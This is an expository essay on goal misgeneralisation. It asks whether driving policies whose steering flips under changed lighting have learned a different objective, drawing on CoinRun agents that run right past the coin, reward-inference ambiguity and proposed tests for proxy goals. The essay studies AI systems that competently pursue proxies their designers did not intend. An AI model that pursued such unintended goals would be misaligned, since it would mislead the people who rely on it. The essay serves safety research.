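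The intended objective, the training loss and the learned function can differ from one another. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) uses driving to illustrate the gap between intent and loss, since the true objective is to drive safely and comfortably and nobody knows how to express that fully as a loss. There can also be a gap between the loss and the function, because training checks the function only on the training images. In the example of left bends filmed in bright light, a policy that used brightness and one that used road edges had the same training error.

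*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three objectives. The ideal objective is what the designers intend, the design objective is the loss, and the revealed objective is the one that best describes what the system does. The revealed objective depends on the setting, so one network could have different revealed objectives by day and by night.

One might argue as follows that a flip reveals a different objective. The designer wants steering to depend on the road and not on brightness. The policy's steering also depends on brightness, so the policy does not compute the intended function. Therefore it has a different objective.

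A single pair of images, one original and one darkened, can show that the policy differs from the intended function. If the darkening is irrelevant to the driving decision, the intended function gives nearly the same output for both. If the policy's outputs differ by more than the tolerance, the policy must differ from the intended function on at least one of the images.

A spurious flip does not by itself show that a policy has a different objective. A calculator with a faulty chip that gives 7 + 5 = 13 does not compute addition, but nobody would infer that it aims at 13. If every error counted as a different objective, "objective" would mean no more than the mapping from inputs to outputs. To show that a policy has another objective, one has to name that objective and show that it predicts behaviour that the error alone does not.

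### Two definitions of goal misgeneralisation

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) define goal misgeneralisation in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. It occurs when an agent trained on a reward R earns little of that reward in an environment unlike those it trained in, because it still acts capably but appears to optimise a different reward, R′. They call R the intended objective and R′ the behavioural objective.

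To make "appears to optimise" precise, they compare two explanations of a trajectory τ, the sequence of situations and actions. One treats the policy as an agent that pursues some reward, and the other treats it as a device that maps inputs to actions by a fixed rule:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) · η(R),  p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) · η(d).

Here η is the prior probability of each reward R or device d. A policy misgeneralises its goal if its reward is low and p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ) on average. The comparison comes from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018), which made a calculation out of the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explaining a system by its mechanism and explaining it by its beliefs and goals.

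Langosco and colleagues tried the calculation on a 20-by-20 grid. For paths that led reliably to the goal's former location, −log p was 14.1 under the agent explanation and 30 under the device explanation, making the agent explanation about 8 million times as likely. For paths that wandered mostly at random, the probability of an agent was only 7%. The researchers generated these paths by rule to be clear examples of each kind, so the result shows only that the method works in easy cases. They acknowledge that the method quickly becomes impractical in complex environments, and a road is far more complex than a grid.

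Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralisation doesn't require a reward, so it also covers policies trained by imitation. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a model in a new setting is capable of the intended task, but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal. A model is capable of a task if a little extra training or prompting would make it perform the task well, and its behaviour is consistent with a goal if it already performs the corresponding task well. The model need not represent the other goal internally. The researchers also ask that this goal be non-trivial and that the model's behaviour be almost optimal for it, which rules out most random errors.

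### The agent that ran past the coin

The standard example uses CoinRun, a simple video game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The character starts at the left end of a level and has to get past obstacles to reach a coin at the right end. The coin is the only source of reward. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 such levels, then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still navigated competently to the right end but generally ignored the coin.

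During training, "get the coin", "reach the end wall" and "move right" all earned the same reward. Moving the coin ruled out "get the coin". To find out whether the agent was heading for the wall or simply moving right, the researchers let the character pass through the wall. It kept going all 114 times it reached the wall, so "move right" is the better description.

The agent picks up the coin when it happens to be in the way. In *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up study, a trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%. The small advantage may come from avoiding monsters and lava. Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible and found that their agent earned almost the same reward as before, which is strong evidence that it was not looking for the coin.

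Even this network doesn't have a single clear objective. It has an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates future reward. The critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a coin made no discernible difference to them. When the wall was permeable, the estimate peaked just before it, but the actor continued through, so inferring the agent's goal from the critic would have led to the wrong prediction of its behaviour.

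Placing the coin at random in only 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. But *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) found goal misgeneralisation in simple grid worlds even after training on randomly varied levels, probably because the standard method maximises average reward. If only 1 level in 10,000 separates the coin from the right end, an agent that always runs right loses at most 0.01% of the average reward. Similarly, a few dim left bends among thousands of bright ones may barely affect a driving policy's average error. Methods that concentrate on levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible reward were more robust, though not perfect.

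### A breakdown in the same game

Langosco and colleagues also changed the contrast of the images the CoinRun agent receives and, in the slides for their talk, classed the result as a failure of capability, not of goals. Changing the contrast is a closer parallel to a lighting flip than moving the coin is.

Shah and colleagues make the same distinction using an agent that has to visit coloured spheres in the right order. In training, it often had a partner that knew the order, and it learned to follow. When they paired it with a partner that took the wrong order, it followed skilfully and kept collecting penalties, although its input included them. It scored far worse than it would have by moving at random. When they instead turned its view upside down, it got stuck in one place.

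The guardrail case looks more like the upside-down view than like CoinRun, because steering into a guardrail serves no evident goal, whereas the CoinRun agent reaches a definite place. Nobody has tested whether a proposed goal such as "head for guardrails in dim light" predicts the steering on any other image.

Confusion is more dangerous for a car travelling at 15 metres per second than for a game character, which can stand still without harm. The usual view that confusion is less dangerous than competent pursuit of the wrong objective is therefore less convincing for cars. *2-D Robustness* (Mikulik, 2019) suggests that total confusion in a new situation may be the better outcome for some systems.

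### Many goals fit the same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from behaviour, and its central difficulty is that many rewards fit the same behaviour. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that infinitely many rewards may be consistent with a policy in a fixed environment. Some of this ambiguity is harmless, since doubling every reward or adding the same amount to each changes no decision. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterises all the changes to a reward that leave the optimal policies the same.

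Other ambiguity matters because the candidate rewards recommend different actions elsewhere. In an example from Shah and colleagues, an assistant learns from how Alice books flights. She picks a non-stop night flight at a price of 7 over a one-stop night flight at 4 and a one-stop day flight at 8. Two scoring rules explain this choice:

| Rule | Non-stop, night, 7 | One stop, night, 4 | One stop, day, 8 |
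|---|---|---|---|
| −1 × price − 5 × stops − 3 if at night | −10 | −12 | −13 |
| +1 × price − 5 × stops + 2 if at night | 9 | 1 | 3 |

Both put Alice's choice first, but an assistant that uses the lower rule will look for expensive night flights.

Further observations can remove this kind of ambiguity. Amin and Singh prove that a tester who can choose the environments freely needs only a small number of them to identify the reward, apart from its scale and any added constant. The permeable wall in CoinRun applies the same idea. However, the proof assumes that the agent always acts optimally for its reward, and that assumption is in doubt when a policy flips.

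Without that assumption, no number of observations is enough to identify the objective. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) model behaviour as a planner p turning a reward R into a policy π, so that p(R) = π. For any policy and any reward, some planner produces that policy from that reward. A wrong turn could come from a good planner with a reward for reaching the guardrail, a planner that acts against its reward for staying on the road, or a planner that ignores rewards. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, because a reversed planner with a reversed reward is about as simple as the original pair. The paper concludes that inferring the reward requires assumptions about what counts as reasonable, which observation can't supply.

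Lane keeping provides a simple case. Let y be the car's distance from the lane centre in metres, and suppose the policy corrects its steering by 2.75° per metre. If darkness adds a constant error of 1°, the steering command is

−2.75 · y + 1 = −2.75 · (y − 0.36).

The same policy can be described as aiming for the lane centre with a fault, or as aiming faultlessly for a line 0.36 metres away. Both descriptions give the same function, so no driving test can tell them apart. Engineers would call it a fault because they know that training rewarded staying near the centre, not because of anything in the car's behaviour.

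### Rival readings of a flip

Many flips look like capability failures, in which the policy misreads the scene. Boloor and colleagues suspected that their simulated car mistook painted black lines for a kerb. If so, swerving away from the lines served the intended goal of staying on the road. Braking for a shadow that the software takes for an obstacle would be a similar mistake.

Even if a flip is a capability failure, it may not disappear as systems improve. A commenter on Mikulik's post suggested that such failures might go away with scale, but *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) points out that even systems with superhuman skill in a narrow domain, such as the game-playing program AlphaZero, were highly vulnerable to attack.

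A flip may instead be evidence of a learned proxy, a goal that coincided with the intended one in training. Shah and colleagues extend this idea to image classifiers, such as one that learned to label any picture containing snow "wolf" because every wolf in its training set was surrounded by snow. They suggest that its goal can be seen as detecting snow. By the same reasoning, a policy that steers left in bright light has the goal of reporting brightness.

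This extension attributes goals too readily. Langosco and colleagues are more cautious, and say that capability and goal failures are hard to separate in supervised learning, where a network learns from labelled examples. Commenters on *2-D Robustness* disagreed about the same issue. One held that a misclassified panda is purely a capability failure because the network is only a classifier. Another asked why it wasn't a failure of objectives, if the objective was to classify pandas accurately.

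A policy can also follow a proxy only in part. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples and to pick up shields against monsters, using short games where monsters were almost always present. In longer games, the agent kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone, but less than it would have if it had always preferred shields. A driving policy that uses both road edges and brightness would be similarly mixed.

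A more sceptical view is that saying a policy trained by imitation has an objective adds nothing. Such a policy never received a reward, and in an open-loop test it only assigns a command to each image. One can always invent a reward of 1 for doing whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else, as Armstrong and Mindermann point out, but this reward gives no predictions beyond those of the policy itself.

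This objection is right about invented rewards but too broad, because an objective can predict a model's behaviour even when training used no reward. Shah and colleagues gave the language model Gopher ten worked examples in which questions about the values of two unknowns came before the calculation. Gopher then often produced redundant questions about sums with no unknowns, such as what the value of 6 was. The objective "ask at least one question first" predicts this behaviour, although Gopher had learned only from text and examples. Likewise, "stay near the lane centre" predicts much of what a good imitation-trained policy does, including how it recovers from positions it has never been in.

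The distinction between the two kinds of failure does not always help in fixing them. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) accepts the distinction as a sensible description of behaviour, but finds that its agents, which set their own targets, fail less in both ways when they are made better at recognising unreachable targets.

### What safety writers infer from driving failures

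Safety writers who cite driving failures mostly draw modest conclusions. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) discusses crashes that the US National Transportation Safety Board investigated. In one, the board found that a Tesla driver had relied too much on Autopilot and had not understood its limits. The paper attributes the crashes mainly to how people used or neglected safety measures, and does not infer that the software had a wrong objective.

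Some work on driving uses the word "alignment" without attributing goals to the network. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) adds alignment to its list of safety concerns, meaning the match between engineers' intentions and the properties that emerge in a trained model. A flip caused by lighting is clearly a mismatch of this kind, whether or not it reveals a different objective. The paper recommends that systems, safety and machine-learning engineers work together more closely.

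*Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2022) sorts failures by cause, using "robustness" for failures in unusual situations and "alignment" for failures from shortcuts learned in training. The same flip would be a robustness failure if the light was outside the training range, and an alignment failure if brightness had accompanied left bends in the training data. Even an alignment failure in this sense wouldn't establish that the policy had a goal.

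A commenter on *2-D Robustness* had heard from a robotics researcher that planners in real self-driving cars can fail because they search only near their starting guess. Engineers wrote the objective into the planner, so the objective is known and a bad path shows that the search failed. An end-to-end policy has no objective written in its code to check, and *Pei and colleagues* simply call the guardrail case an erroneous behaviour.

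### Tests for an alternative goal

A tester can look for evidence of a different goal by checking whether the policy still drives competently after the change, whether one goal predicts its behaviour across many scenes, and whether it returns to that goal when disturbed.

Competence is best judged in closed loop, and an absence of collisions isn't enough to show it, since a plan may be safe only because it is short. Shah and colleagues' definition suggests also checking how much retraining the policy needs. When Theodoridis and colleagues retrained only the part of ReCogDrive that produces the plan, the policy began to avoid inserted hazards, so the rest of the network had probably been detecting them already. If a policy that flips in dim light recovers after equally limited retraining, missing information is a less likely cause of the flip.

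For prediction across scenes, Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, provide a model. They trained 108 agents to find objects of particular shapes and colours in mazes, then tested each agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects. They gave every object a score and assumed that

P(agent chooses A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B))).

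If an agent chooses A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, the formula predicts that it will choose A over C 88% of the time. Although nothing in training required such consistency, scores fitted to three-quarters of the data correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, compared with about 50% for guessing.

The goal an agent learns is harder to predict. Brown and Young's agents tended to generalise by shape more than by colour, but an agent that Langosco and colleagues trained to find a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Goals learned early in training also persisted after later training on something else. Driving VLAs are trained in several stages, so the loss used in the last stage may be a poor guide to their behaviour.

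A driving test should likewise use new scenes. Suppose a tester proposes a goal for the policy and uses it to predict the direction of 20 new flips. Guessing would get 15 or more right only 2% of the time. But a tester who tries 50 goals on the same 20 flips should expect about one to do that well by luck, so the best-scoring goal should be tested again on new flips.

The disturbance test distinguishes a policy that pursues a goal from one that follows a simpler rule. A tester pushes the simulated car off its path, to each side in turn, and checks whether it heads back towards the supposed goal. A policy can home in on the sun or a painted line because these move across the image as the car turns. Overall brightness stays much the same whichever way the car points, unless it turns towards the light, so a policy that steers left whenever the image is bright keeps turning left and doesn't head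 back towards anything.

| Case | Competent after the change? | Does one alternative goal predict it? | Does it return when disturbed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun agent | Yes | Yes, moving right | Probably, since it gets past obstacles |
| Guardrail image pair | Unknown | None evident | Untested |
| Old DAVE robot in low sun | Unknown | Perhaps, heading for the sun | Untested |
| Nvidia's networks on warped video | Yes, in simulation | Partly, following the recorded driver | Probably |
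| CARLA policies with target points | Mostly | Yes, reaching the nearest point | Yes |

The target-point policies are the most similar to the CoinRun agent. When Jaeger and colleagues forced the cars out of their lanes, the rule "head for the nearest target point" predicted both the good recoveries and the cut corners. TransFuser behaved this way even though it had the information it needed to follow the road. This case supports the idea that driving policies can learn proxy goals. But because target points are relevant to driving, it doesn't show that decision flips caused by lighting reveal such goals.

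Nvidia's networks show why the training loss should be distinguished from the function a network learns. The loss had rewarded them for matching the recorded driver, so although their drift towards the driver's path looks like a wrong goal, the gap was mainly between what the engineers intended and what the loss rewarded.

### A policy that repeats its last action

A policy that repeats its last action is an intermediate case between a breakdown and a wrong goal. Its errors follow one rule in every scene, so they aren't random. Causal confusion can produce such a policy, as in the brake-light example.

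The rule of repeating the last action fails the disturbance test, however. Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres per second with its road wheels straight, and something knocks them 2° to the left. A policy with the goal of staying in the lane steers back. A policy that repeats its last action holds the 2°, and in the bicycle model the car crosses the left lane line in about 0.8 seconds. After a knock to the right, it crosses the right line instead. The policy doesn't return the car to any particular place or path, so the rule predicts its actions but doesn't describe a goal.

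This policy is clearly a device under Langosco and colleagues' definition, because a fixed rule from the last action to the next describes it completely. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, "repeat the last action" could count as a goal that the policy achieves perfectly, unless it is ruled out as trivial. They give no exact standard for what is trivial.

The cars that stopped in CARLA and never set off again may have been repeating the action that usually goes with a speed of zero, or they may have had something like a goal of standing still. A tester could distinguish these by starting the same car at 5 metres per second on an empty street. A policy that copies the usual action for its current speed should keep going, while one with the goal of standing still should brake.
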